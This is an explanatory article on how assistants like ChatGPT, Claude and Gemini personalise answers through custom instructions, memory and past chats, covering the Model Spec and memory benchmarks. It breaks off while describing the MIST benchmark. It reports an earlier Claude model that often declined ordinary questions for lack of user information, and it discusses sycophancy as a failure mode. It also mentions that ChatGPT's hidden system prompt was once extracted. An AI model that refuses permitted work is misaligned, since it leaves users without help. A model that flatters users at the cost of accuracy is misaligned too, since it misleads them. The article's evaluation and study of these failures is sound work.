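# Personalising language model assistants through memory, custom instructions and past conversations

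## How an assistant can be adapted to a user without changing the model

Personalisation means that an AI assistant can give two people different answers to the same question because the system holds information about each of them. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece after training on an enormous amount of earlier writing. The company usually keeps notes about the user outside the model and adds them to the model's input as ordinary text when the user asks for something. This lets the assistant mention a user's job or diet without the model having been trained on those facts.

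### What a model has in front of it

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them in small steps, but once the company releases the model, they do not change while it answers. A frozen model uses the same weights for every user.

The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or parts of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The text a model can read when it produces an answer is called its context window, and has a maximum length. It usually begins with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the model should behave. The conversation follows, with the user's latest request at the end.

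Within one chat, the assistant appears to remember what the user said earlier because those messages are still in the context window. A new chat starts without them, and the model keeps no trace of them because its weights never changed. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* uses the computing term "stateless" for Claude as it was before it had memory. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) likened such chatbots to brilliant interns who forget everything once the meeting ends. The comparison is a little generous, because a frozen model only has the transcript and doesn't learn during the chat as an intern would during a meeting.

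### Two places to put the user

Write θ for the weights, s for the system prompt, x for the request (together with anything said earlier in the same chat) and y for the answer. Without personalisation, the system draws its answer from

π_θ(y | s, x)

which stands for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer y when s and x are in its context window. The model builds this up token by token: if y_t is the t-th token of the answer and y_<t the tokens before it, then

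π_θ(y | s, x) = ∏_t π_θ(y_t | s, x, y_<t).

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the person asking. Whatever she said last month is in neither s nor x, and θ is the same as it was, so her answer comes from the same distribution as a stranger's. (The wording may still differ, since the software usually picks tokens partly by chance.)

To adapt the answer to a user u, a developer can add something to the text or alter the weights. The first route gives

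π_θ(y | s, c_u, x)

where c_u is the user context, all the text about that user in the context window. It can include custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user writes and the system applies to every new chat. It can include memory entries, single stored notes such as "is vegetarian", or a profile, a running summary of the user that a model writes from many conversations. And it can include passages from the old chats themselves.

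The second route is fine-tuning, further training that changes a model's weights. Done separately for each user, it gives

π_(θ+Δ_u)(y | s, x)

where Δ_u is the change of weights for user u, in practice often a small add-on called an adapter. Nothing stops a developer from combining the two, with a c_u on top of a Δ_u. But the memory features that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe in their help pages all work by the first route.

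OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of its 2026 memory system, includes an example of how much c_u can change the answer while x stays fixed. A user asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering in an underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it starts from the camera, housing and flashes the user owns, picks out one particular trigger, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both of the user's flash models. OpenAI chose which answers to publish, so the example is weak evidence of how often memory helps this much.

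### Five steps from a remark to an answer

Suppose a user called Ana tells her assistant in March that she is vegetarian and lives in Leeds. In June she moves to Lyon, and in July she starts eating fish again.

What Ana said in March can affect an answer in April only if text passes through five steps: write, store, select, insert and answer. Ana can write the text herself, in her custom instructions. Otherwise a model writes it by extraction, which turns a conversation into memory entries. Here the entries might be "is vegetarian" and "lives in Leeds". The system then stores them outside the model, and may keep them separately from the original chat. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it.

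In April Ana opens a new chat and asks for a dinner recipe. Her diet is relevant to this request, but her city hardly is. Years of chats may not fit into the context window, so the system has to select the stored entries or past passages relevant to the current request, a process called retrieval. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching a user's history for every response. Claude also uses retrieval to search past chats, and Anthropic makes each search visible in the conversation.

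Next the system inserts the selected text into the context window. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions in 2023, a writer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal how this worked, and the software developer Simon Willison (2023) published the result on his blog. The user's text came after a note in the system prompt, which said that this profile would appear in every conversation and was therefore irrelevant to 99% of requests. The model was instructed to consider quietly how closely the request was related to the profile before answering. The revealed text may not be an exact copy of the original. If it is close, the first version had no separate selection step, and OpenAI included the whole profile every time and relied on the model to ignore most of it.

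In the last step, the model generates its answer. Here c_u has no special authority. It is more text in the context window, which makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. A model with "is vegetarian" in its context will probably suggest lentils, but it can still suggest chicken.

Ana's two changes over the summer make this harder because they are of different kinds. Her move to Lyon replaces an old fact, while eating fish only amends one. She has said nothing about eating meat, so a system that deletes "is vegetarian" in July without replacing it may suggest steak. A system that only adds notes will list both Leeds and Lyon as her home. Developers are familiar with stale memories. In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from a trip asks for takeaway that is still open tonight, and ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore.

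If Ana moves from Leeds to Lyon, asks for a restaurant in August and gets one in Leeds, the answer alone doesn't show which step failed, and each possible fault needs a different fix. The move may never have been recorded. The memory store may hold both cities and the software may have selected the wrong one. Or the software may have inserted "lives in Lyon" and the model gave it too little weight.

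### From written instructions to background memory

Consumer products have added to this sequence of steps gradually, and they have generally moved towards having the system do the writing instead of the user. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (20 July 2023) presented custom instructions as a way to avoid the friction of starting every conversation afresh. The feature was available to paying subscribers first.

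Saved memories followed in 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small number of users on 13 February. The company dates the launch to April, and in September it extended the feature to free accounts generally. ChatGPT wrote these memories during the chat, relying on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for subscribers. In June it gave free users a lighter version that covered recent chats.

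*ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the next large change on 4 June 2026. OpenAI had rebuilt "dreaming", its name for a background process that combines many conversations into one continually revised memory. Subscribers in the United States got it first, and OpenAI later extended it to more countries and plans (Kosmo, *Neue Memory-Funktion*). Cost seems to have been part of the reason everyone else had to wait, since OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to serve free users by about a factor of five.

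Claude went through similar stages more quickly. In August 2025 it could search past chats when a user asked it to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported that business customers got automatic memory on 11 September. Individual subscribers got it in October. That version used a summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 25 August 2026 describe its replacement, a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete. Claude now saves these during the chat instead of in a daily update. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, including free ones, and off by default for organisations.

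Google gave paying Gemini subscribers memory across chats in February 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page*. At first, users had to ask Gemini to refer back to earlier chats. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Temporary Chat' and 'personal context'* (2025) reported that from 13 August 2025 Gemini could learn from past chats without being asked, if the user had the setting on. Google later let users import memories and chat history from rival assistants, according to its *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026).

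For most of this time, Gemini users had no good way to see what it had stored about them, and some complained that they could not edit or delete individual memories. On 10 November, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) described the remedy, a page that sorts what Gemini holds about a user into categories such as work and relationships, lets the user edit it and keeps a history of changes. Officially, the page is for adults in the United States who have a paid plan and use Gemini in English. Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country, so it is unclear who can actually use it.

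### Training the shared model is something else

A provider may also use people's chats to train the next version of the model that everyone uses. This changes the weights from θ to some θ′, but it is not the second route, because Ana and the student in Kraków both get the same θ′, which has no subscript u. Even if Ana's chats were among the vast number in the training data, the new model still needs a c_u to identify the person now asking about dinner as Ana.

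Remembering a chat and training on it are easy to confuse because both start with the company storing it. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it does not train on content from business and education workspaces. Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) points out that turning off either ChatGPT's memory setting or its training setting leaves the other unchanged.

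Gemini ties memory more closely to model training. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may use a person's saved activity to train its models while the Keep activity setting is on. Keverenge, citing Google's support page, notes that the new Memory summary works only with that setting on. Under these published rules, a user who wants to use the summary to inspect what Gemini has stored about her must therefore accept that her chats may also be used for training.

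### What to ask of either route

A provider can adapt an assistant to Ana by adding text to the model's input, by changing the model's weights, or by doing both. The choice depends on three questions.

An adaptation may be easier to change precisely in c_u than in Δ_u. In August, Ana wants to replace Leeds with Lyon and keep everything else the same. In c_u, that could mean editing a single word, provided there is only one copy of the note. Δ_u has no word to edit, so the developer would have to train again, which might change other behaviour along with the city.

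A company can show users the text that adapts an assistant to them, whereas a list of several million numbers would be meaningless to them. But the company may not show all of the text. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out, and that the sources listed under an answer may not cover every factor that shaped it.

With a frozen model, the developer has only one set of weights to test, though the number of possible user contexts is practically endless. A developer who has kept a record of s, c_u and x can run Ana's request again with one note removed and compare the answers. Per-user fine-tuning produces a different model for every customer, and good results on one do not guarantee good results on another.

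Besides stale facts, another thing to check for is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A system that holds notes on what a user believes and hopes has more material for telling her what she would like to hear. Sycophancy is not always easy to distinguish from legitimate adaptation, but for questions of fact the notation offers a fair test. Ana's diet may properly decide which recipe she gets, but the correct figure for how much iron the dish contains does not depend on c_u. If the assistant's answer about the iron becomes more favourable when her notes mention that she hopes to get enough without meat, it has failed the test.

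## Instructions that users write themselves

The most direct way for Ana to get her diet into c_u is to type it. She opens ChatGPT's settings, finds the field for custom instructions and writes "I am vegetarian". No model has to work out which of her remarks are worth keeping. OpenAI separates its two features along this line: custom instructions are direct guidance from the user, whereas memory can use information that develops over many conversations. (The separation isn't complete, since ChatGPT's memory may also draw on the custom instructions.)

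### The forms in use

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people on the Free and Go plans can save up to 1,500 characters of instructions, and people on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans up to 5,000 (very roughly 250 and 800 words of English, respectively). The higher limit was added later, as an earlier version of the page gave 1,500 characters without distinguishing between plans. Ana's instructions apply to her chats on the web, on her computer and on her phone. They don't apply in other companies' apps that run on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI expects the developers of those apps to write a system message instead.

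ChatGPT users can pick a base style from a menu and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emoji, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI made one model's default personality more conversational and titled the announcement "Personality System Prompt Update", which suggests that an assistant's manner depends at least partly on text given to the model. OpenAI writes that text, and the user only chooses from the options. The French company Mistral lets users choose a tone from a menu and then describe a role, a preferred format or other background in a free-text field, according to its *Set custom instructions*. Mistral also recommends the feature to teams that want answers in their own terminology.

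Some instructions apply only to part of a user's work. ChatGPT and Claude let people attach instructions to a project, a workspace for related chats and files, so that a rule about footnotes in a thesis doesn't affect unrelated chats. Programmers often keep instructions for a coding assistant in a text file beside the code. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, reads a file named CLAUDE.md when a session starts. Colleagues can edit the file together, in which case it describes the team's habits more than one person's.

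### What the software does with the text

The version of ChatGPT that Willison documented in 2023 put users' custom instructions in the system prompt, before the conversation. As a chat grows, more text separates an instruction such as "I am vegetarian" from a later question about dinner.

When Ana changes her instructions, the change can technically reach the chats she already has open, because the software can build a new context window for every answer. OpenAI's help page states that changes apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, but an answer further down the same page states that they affect only future conversations. The second statement may be left over from an earlier design, because a user who posted *Presets for custom instructions and chat-specific, editable custom instructions* on OpenAI's forum complained that changes applied only to new chats. Mistral states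 that new instructions apply only to new tasks.

Even where edited instructions apply to an existing chat, the old answers remain in it. If Ana deletes "I am vegetarian" from her settings and returns to a chat containing six lentil recipes, those recipes still make a seventh more likely. A new chat is a better test of whether her edit has worked.

A user can choose whether ChatGPT applies her custom instructions to a temporary chat, but only before the chat starts. If she uses a third-party plug-in, the model may share relevant details from her instructions with the plug-in's developer. Unless she opts out, OpenAI also uses data from her custom instructions to train its models to adapt to such text "without overdoing it".

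### Whose instruction takes priority

The context window contains other instructions besides Ana's. OpenAI sets out how its models should rank them in the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants the models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking, called the "chain of command", fundamentally unchanged.

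OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) divides that chain into five levels. Root rules apply in every conversation, and no message can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Next come the instructions of developers, the companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software, and then the instructions of users. At the bottom are guidelines, which are defaults that users can override without saying so directly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. There are also defaults at the user level, but Ana has to override those explicitly.

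Users can change a good deal about style through custom instructions, but much less about safety. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, where the safety boundary takes priority. Putting that request in custom instructions would not give it higher priority. When OpenAI launched custom instructions, it described software meant to keep people from saving instructions that break its usage policies, and said the model can refuse or ignore instructions that would lead to answers that break those policies.

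The rank of a custom instruction isn't obvious. Under the 2025 text, an instruction takes the level of the message that contains it, and quoted text has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some. In the 2023 arrangement, Ana's words appeared inside OpenAI's own system prompt. They can't sensibly have had the rank of a system message, or any user could gain that rank by filling in a form. The better reading is that OpenAI's note around her words gave them the authority of a user's instructions.

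In the Spec, OpenAI promises that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level. Taken literally, this would prevent a custom instruction from changing a user-level default that the same person could change by typing in the chat. OpenAI can hardly have intended that. The promise appears in a list of the company's own commitments, so it probably limits how OpenAI adapts its products, not what a user may explicitly ask for.

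The 2026 version also treats a description of the user differently from a request. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, people who have called themselves committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision, unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan view. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the general rule that a user may ask the model to adopt a perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what she would like to hear. The legal analysis should therefore change if she writes "argue the Democratic side", but not if she only writes "I am a Democrat". This is close to the test with the iron content of Ana's dinner, and it lets Ana get a one-sided answer by asking for one.

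Anthropic guides Claude's behaviour with a constitution, a written set of principles. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec, and thinks the difference has, if anything, grown. Rules let a user whose instructions conflict work out in advance which one should prevail. An approach based more on character depends on the model's judgement, though that could serve her better in a case the rules did not foresee.

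### Ana asks for fish

In July, Ana opens a new chat and asks for a recipe for grilled mackerel. Her custom instructions still contain "I am vegetarian".

The 2025 rule is that an instruction no longer applies if a later message at the same level contradicts it. Ana wrote both the instruction and the request, and the request came later, so the model should give her a mackerel recipe rather than a vegetarian substitute. The 2026 text supports the same answer for a different reason. It has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. On this view, "I am vegetarian" is evidence about what Ana wants, but her request for mackerel is far better evidence about what she wants for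 this meal. Mowshowitz reads the new guidance as meaning that a user's history should not override the details of a request.

Clubic describes a request that conflicts with a user's earlier instruction. The user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate dessert. The model should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask.

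Ana's sentence is weaker than his, because he asked for help resisting a temptation and she only described herself. She may also be cooking for a guest. Asking her would do little harm, but she wrote nothing that makes it necessary. The model would have more reason to ask if she had written "I am trying to stay vegetarian, so hold me to it". If she had written "I am allergic to fish", giving her the recipe without comment would be careless, because the new Spec also tells the model to check when it expects the user might not stand by a request on reflection.

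All of this settles only one answer. The text in Ana's settings stays the same, so her next new chat begins with "I am vegetarian" again. Suppose that in August she asks for dinner ideas without mentioning fish, so no instructions conflict. If the mackerel chat from July is not in the context window, the model has no reason to suggest fish. If it is, the model has to decide whether Ana made an exception in July or changed her diet. The Spec's example of job offers, which Infobae reports, offers some help. When comparing offers for someone who once mentioned that predictable hours matter to her, the model may use that priority as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. For Ana, it would be enough for the model to mention that its suggestions are all vegetarian.

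Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard cases. The chocolate dessert example seems open to that objection, since the user's confirmation removes any doubt. Ana's question in August is harder because nothing she has said settles it.

The Spec also describes OpenAI's aims. In *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes the company as saying that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. He adds that only use will show how close they come.

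### How well models keep to a stated preference

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduce PrefEval, a benchmark that measures whether models follow preferences users have mentioned earlier. In their opening example, a user says that she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. An answer to any of the benchmark's questions that would suit most people will probably violate what this user said, so a model can't do well by giving good general advice.

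The researchers prepared 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, on 20 everyday topics. They expressed each preference in three ways, for a total of 3,000 test cases. Between the preference and the question, they inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations. Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged whether each answer respected the preference and was still helpful. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found errors in 5%.

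Without any prompting, the models forgot their manners quickly. Average accuracy fell from around 80% to below 30% once five turns separated the preference from the question. Between 30 and 300 turns it came close to zero for every model in the main comparison. Zhao and colleagues then tried adding a single sentence before the answer, reminding the model to consider what the user had said about her preferences. These are the results for three of the stronger models of the time on one topic, restaurants for travellers:

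| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, the reminder raised Gemini's accuracy from 7% to 91% without repeating the preference. Gemini could therefore already find the preference, and its main fault was not applying it unprompted. At 300 turns, the reminder did not help Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could no longer find the preference among some 103,000 tokens of other text. o1-preview could still find it, but usually failed to use it without the reminder. Zhao and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair because o1-preview can use extra computation to reason before it answers.

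All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Reasoning like o1-preview's is now common, so current assistants may well do better over long conversations, though how much better can't be determined from these percentages. Finding a preference and acting on it are worth testing separately in any new model, since a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

Reminders also led some models to invent preferences, and often led Claude 3 Sonnet to decline to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. For most models the best method was retrieval, in which the software found the earlier exchanges most similar to the question and placed them in the prompt.

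The results on conflicting preferences are more encouraging for Ana. The researchers placed two contradictory preferences in a 100-turn conversation and tested whether the model followed the later one. It did so more often than when the conversation contained only the later preference. They guess that repeated talk of preferences draws the model's attention to them. A change of mind, at least when the user states it, seems to be less of a problem than a single remark that the model overlooks.

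PrefEval tests custom instructions only indirectly, because it places the preference in the conversation, though normally at the very start, near where custom instructions would go. A system prompt can also come with its own reminder, as ChatGPT's did in 2023, although that reminder was at the opposite end of the context window from the question. Custom instructions probably have another advantage in very long chats, because the software supplies them from the settings and not from the transcript. According to OpenAI's 2025 Spec, ChatGPT cuts a conversation down when it no longer fits, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not be aware of it. A remark from the first message can be lost this way.

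A developer can also train the shared model to make better use of what any user tells it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on 80% of the topics and tested it on the others. Without any reminder, the fine-tuned model did better than the original model did with retrieval. The training conversations had at most ten unrelated turns, but the improvement carried over to conversations with 70.

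### What the user has to do

Custom instructions contain only what the user thought to write. A user may know that she doesn't eat meat but not realise that she dislikes long introductions until several have annoyed her. She then has to open the settings and put the preference into words, and many people will just skip the introductions instead.

PrefEval suggests that models find it easier to follow a preference that the user has stated plainly than one they have to infer. In one part of the test, the user revealed her preference only by accepting some of the assistant's suggestions and rejecting others. In another, she revealed it in passing during a longer conversation about something else. Even with the reminder, models did worse in both parts than they did with stated preferences.

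Users also have to keep their instructions up to date. In *Custom Instructions Should Be Managed Like Mission-Critical Prompts*, the Substack writer sfeilden found that long sets of instructions become repetitive and contradictory, with details of finished projects mixed in among lasting principles. To fix this, the writer uploaded all eight previous versions to ChatGPT and had it reconcile them. This is the account of one unusually diligent user. The model did much of the drafting, so the user only partly wrote the resulting instructions, but could still read and reject them.

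The great advantage of the method is that Ana can read everything in the field in a minute or two. Her data export from OpenAI also includes it, and when a custom instruction has contributed to an answer, ChatGPT may list it among the sources below. She can't see the text that OpenAI puts around her instructions, but she can read the instructions themselves rather than a summary. They also stay the same until she edits them. In August her settings still contain "I am vegetarian", and she has to change it to "I eat fish but not meat" herself.

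## How conversations are turned into stored memories

If Ana's custom instructions contain a mistake, it stays there until she corrects it. With memory features, a model writes and corrects the notes for her. It may write a note when she asks, on its own during a chat, or later in the background, using many chats at once. In each case, Ana no longer writes the text in c_u herself, and anything the model leaves out or gets wrong can affect every answer that draws on the note.

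### Entries saved on request

Suppose Ana types "remember that I'm vegetarian" into ChatGPT. Under the saved-memories system, the model answers her and also sends the text of a new memory entry to a separate tool called bio, which stores it and returns a fixed confirmation. The model chooses how to word the fact Ana asked it to save, and its wording can change the meaning. For example, "prefers vegetarian recipes" could be read as allowing some meat, unlike "is vegetarian".

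In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used those confirmations to measure how often people ask for an entry. Eighty regular users requested their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The files contained 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users. The researchers searched the message before each entry for wording such as "remember", "save" or "note that", and found it in 84 cases (4%). ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without a request that the search could detect.

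A keyword search probably misses some requests, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". But requests would make up half of the entries only if the search missed more than nine out of ten of them. The result fits poorly with OpenAI's later statement that saved memories relied on strong cues. In practice, a plain "I'm vegetarian" must often have been enough to create a saved memory.

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. They also found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless asked. About half of the entries described a state of mind, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. The figures for sensitive content are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and on a sample of 100 entries it agreed with the human annotators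 about personal data only 74% of the time.

### Extraction during a chat

OpenAI has not published the rules that determine what ChatGPT saves. Mem0, a company that sells memory software to developers of AI assistants, has published an algorithm with two phases, extraction and update (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025).

Extraction starts whenever a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user, m_(t−1), and the assistant's reply, m_t. The software adds a running summary S of the whole conversation history and up to ten recent messages, R, and gives all of it to a model φ:

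φ(S, R, m_(t−1), m_t) = {ω_1, …, ω_n}

Each ω_i is a candidate fact, such as "lives in Leeds". S and R are included to help the model interpret the new pair, because a message like "I've moved there" is unclear without the one before it.

In the update phase, the software looks up the ten stored entries closest in meaning to each candidate. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A model then reads the candidate next to those entries and chooses one of four operations. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, it should choose as follows:

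- ADD, if no stored entry is similar to the candidate.
- DELETE, if the candidate contradicts a stored entry. The software removes the old entry.
- UPDATE, if the candidate adds to a stored entry. The software replaces the old entry, provided the new one contains more information.
- NOOP (no operation) in all other cases, for example when Ana repeats that she is vegetarian.

Here is what happens to Ana's facts if the software follows the pseudocode to the letter:

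| Month | Candidate fact | Operation | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | is vegetarian | ADD | is vegetarian |
| March | lives in Leeds | ADD | is vegetarian; lives in Leeds |
| June | lives in Lyon | DELETE | is vegetarian |
| July | eats fish | DELETE | (empty) |

In June the software deletes the memory about Leeds, but the DELETE branch has no step that adds one about Lyon. In July it does the same with her diet. Ana has told the assistant four things, all true when she said them, and none of them is now stored. If she mentions Lyon again in August, the software will add it, because nothing similar is left in the store.

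The model might instead classify eating fish as an addition to "is vegetarian" rather than a contradiction. Then "eats fish" replaces the old entry if it contains more information, but the pseudocode doesn't specify how to measure that. Replacing the old entry loses the fact that Ana avoids meat, while keeping it leaves out the fact that she eats fish. The store will contain the entry she needs, "eats fish but not meat", only if the extraction model combines the old fact with the new one when it writes the candidate.

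The pseudocode is probably a simplification. In the running system, a language model chooses the operation, and it may well replace Leeds with Lyon in one step. The result then depends on the model's judgement and on small differences in wording. For example, "Moved from Leeds to Lyon in June" looks like an addition to the stored "lives in Leeds", while "lives in Lyon" looks like a contradiction.

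Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as a graph, with Ana and Leeds as points and "lives in" as the line between them. When a new fact conflicts with an old one, this version keeps the old line but marks it as invalid, so the assistant could still work out where Ana lived in April.

Mem0's developers tested both versions on LoCoMo, a set of ten conversations of about 26,000 tokens each, with some 200 questions about each conversation. Another model, instructed to be generous, judged the answers. It accepted 66.9% of them when the context window held Mem0's entries, 68.4% with the graph version, and 72.9% when the context window held the whole conversation. The entries had therefore lost some of the information the questions required, but they made answering much faster. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 1.4 seconds with Mem0 and at least 17 seconds with the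 full conversation. These are a vendor's tests of its own product.

ChatGPT's saved memories scored 52.9% in the same comparison, and only 21.7% on questions about time. Most entries lacked a date, even though the researchers had asked ChatGPT to include one. The test was unnatural for ChatGPT, since the researchers pasted in conversations between two other people. But missing dates matter for ordinary users too, because an undated note such as "is going to Singapore in July" doesn't show which July it means.

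### Keeping the old fact beside the new one

In April 2026, Mem0 dropped two of the four operations, update and delete, so the software now only adds memories. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates sometimes erased important parts of the original fact, and that deletions sometimes removed information needed to answer a later question. In its example, which is much like Ana's, a user moves from New York to San Francisco and both cities stay in the store, so the assistant can understand a remark about "your old neighbourhood".

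Under this rule, Ana's store contains all four facts, and the question of whether eating fish contradicts being vegetarian is put off from July until she asks for dinner. At that point, "is vegetarian" and "eats fish" may both be in the context window. According to Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for developers moving to the new version, retrieval is supposed to resolve this by ranking current information higher. The guide also warns that the number of memories will keep growing.

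The company's own scores suggest that this works better for replaced facts than for conflicting ones. On LongMemEval, another memory benchmark, its score for questions about updated knowledge rose from 79.5 to 93.6. On BEAM, which uses far longer histories, the new algorithm scored only 35.7 on resolving contradictions at a million tokens, the lowest of its ten categories. Ana's move resembles the LongMemEval questions, and her change of diet may be closer to the BEAM ones.

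### Profiles written in the background

Mem0's original algorithm rechecks a stored fact only when a new message arrives, but some facts go out of date without one. If a user tells ChatGPT that she is going to Singapore in July and never mentions the trip again, the saved entry becomes misleading in August. OpenAI describes this as a main weakness of saved memories.

Entries could also be true separately but misleading together. Thurrott quotes an example from OpenAI's FAQ in which the store contains both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The second doesn't make the first false, so a check for contradictions might keep both. But a person who knew both would not recommend a long run.

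Dreaming, OpenAI's background process, updates its notes as time passes, even if the user doesn't mention the subject again. In OpenAI's example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, so the note stays accurate in later years. According to OpenAI's help page, memory can also draw on files and connected services such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

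The result is closer to a profile than to a list of notes. According to The Decoder, the summary that users see sorts the information under headings such as work, hobbies, travel and education. For Ana, a process that reads her chats from March, June and July together could write that she moved from Leeds to Lyon in June and now eats fish but not meat. The announcement gives examples of good results but no algorithm, so readers can't tell from it whether the process would do this.

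OpenAI did publish scores. It compared the system of 2025, which combined saved memories with a first version of dreaming, with the system of June 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports these results:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

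OpenAI tests recall with requests like the one about underwater photography. It may test preferences by asking for meal ideas for a vegetarian. The third test uses questions whose right answer changes over time, and the failure rate on that test fell from 47.8% to 24.9%.

These are the company's internal tests of its own product. They also measure the final answer, so they can't separate gains from better notes from gains from a model that uses the notes better. Even the 2026 system failed more than a quarter of the tests on preferences, the category that includes Ana's diet.

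### Claude's topics and projects

Anthropic has moved from summarising chats daily to saving topics during the chat. Under the old system, if a user mentioned a change in the morning, an ordinary chat that evening could still start with the old information, unless the user had told Claude directly to update its memory. In Anthropic's example of the new system, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the new date is available in the next conversation. The user can also tell Claude to remember something.

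Saving memories immediately avoids the delay, but they can still go out of date, as with the trip to Singapore. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe any process that, like dreaming, revisits old topics. A topic about a July trip may therefore still describe it as upcoming after it has ended, until the user or a later chat changes it.

Claude may not store everything that would be useful. By default it does not store topics such as health, religion or politics, though users can allow them. It never saves some information, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even on request. If Ana explains in July that she eats fish because her doctor found her iron low, Claude should leave out the medical reason unless she has allowed sensitive topics. A written rule does not prove what the software stores. Dash and colleagues, who did not examine Claude, found health information in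 a third of their participants' ChatGPT memories, even though OpenAI had a similar rule at the time.

Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project. If Ana tells Claude about a guest's nut allergy in a project for planning her sister's wedding, the allergy stays in that project and can't affect the dinner suggestions she gets elsewhere. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* says the separation helps keep irrelevant information out of the context window. It also reports that Claude summarises a project's work at the end of each day, so Claude still writes some memory in the background. But if Ana mentions her move only in the wedding project, that information won't be available in her other chats. She can put facts that should apply everywhere, including in projects, in a profile section of the memory settings.

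### When the user was mistaken

A note can record exactly what Ana said and still lead to a bad answer. Suppose she insists that lentils are as good a source of iron as steak, and the assistant replies that the body absorbs iron from plants less easily. If the extraction model writes only "believes lentils are as good a source of iron as steak", then when she asks about iron three months later, the context window will contain her belief but not the correction.

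In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIST to measure this effect. They work at Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, and say they did not collaborate with the makers of the memory systems they tested. MIST has 598 questions: 198 on graduate-level science, 200 on medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with two possible actions. For each question, a model invented a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong option. Two copies of a model then acted out a short chat, one as a user who held on to the misconception and the other as an assistant that politely corrected it.

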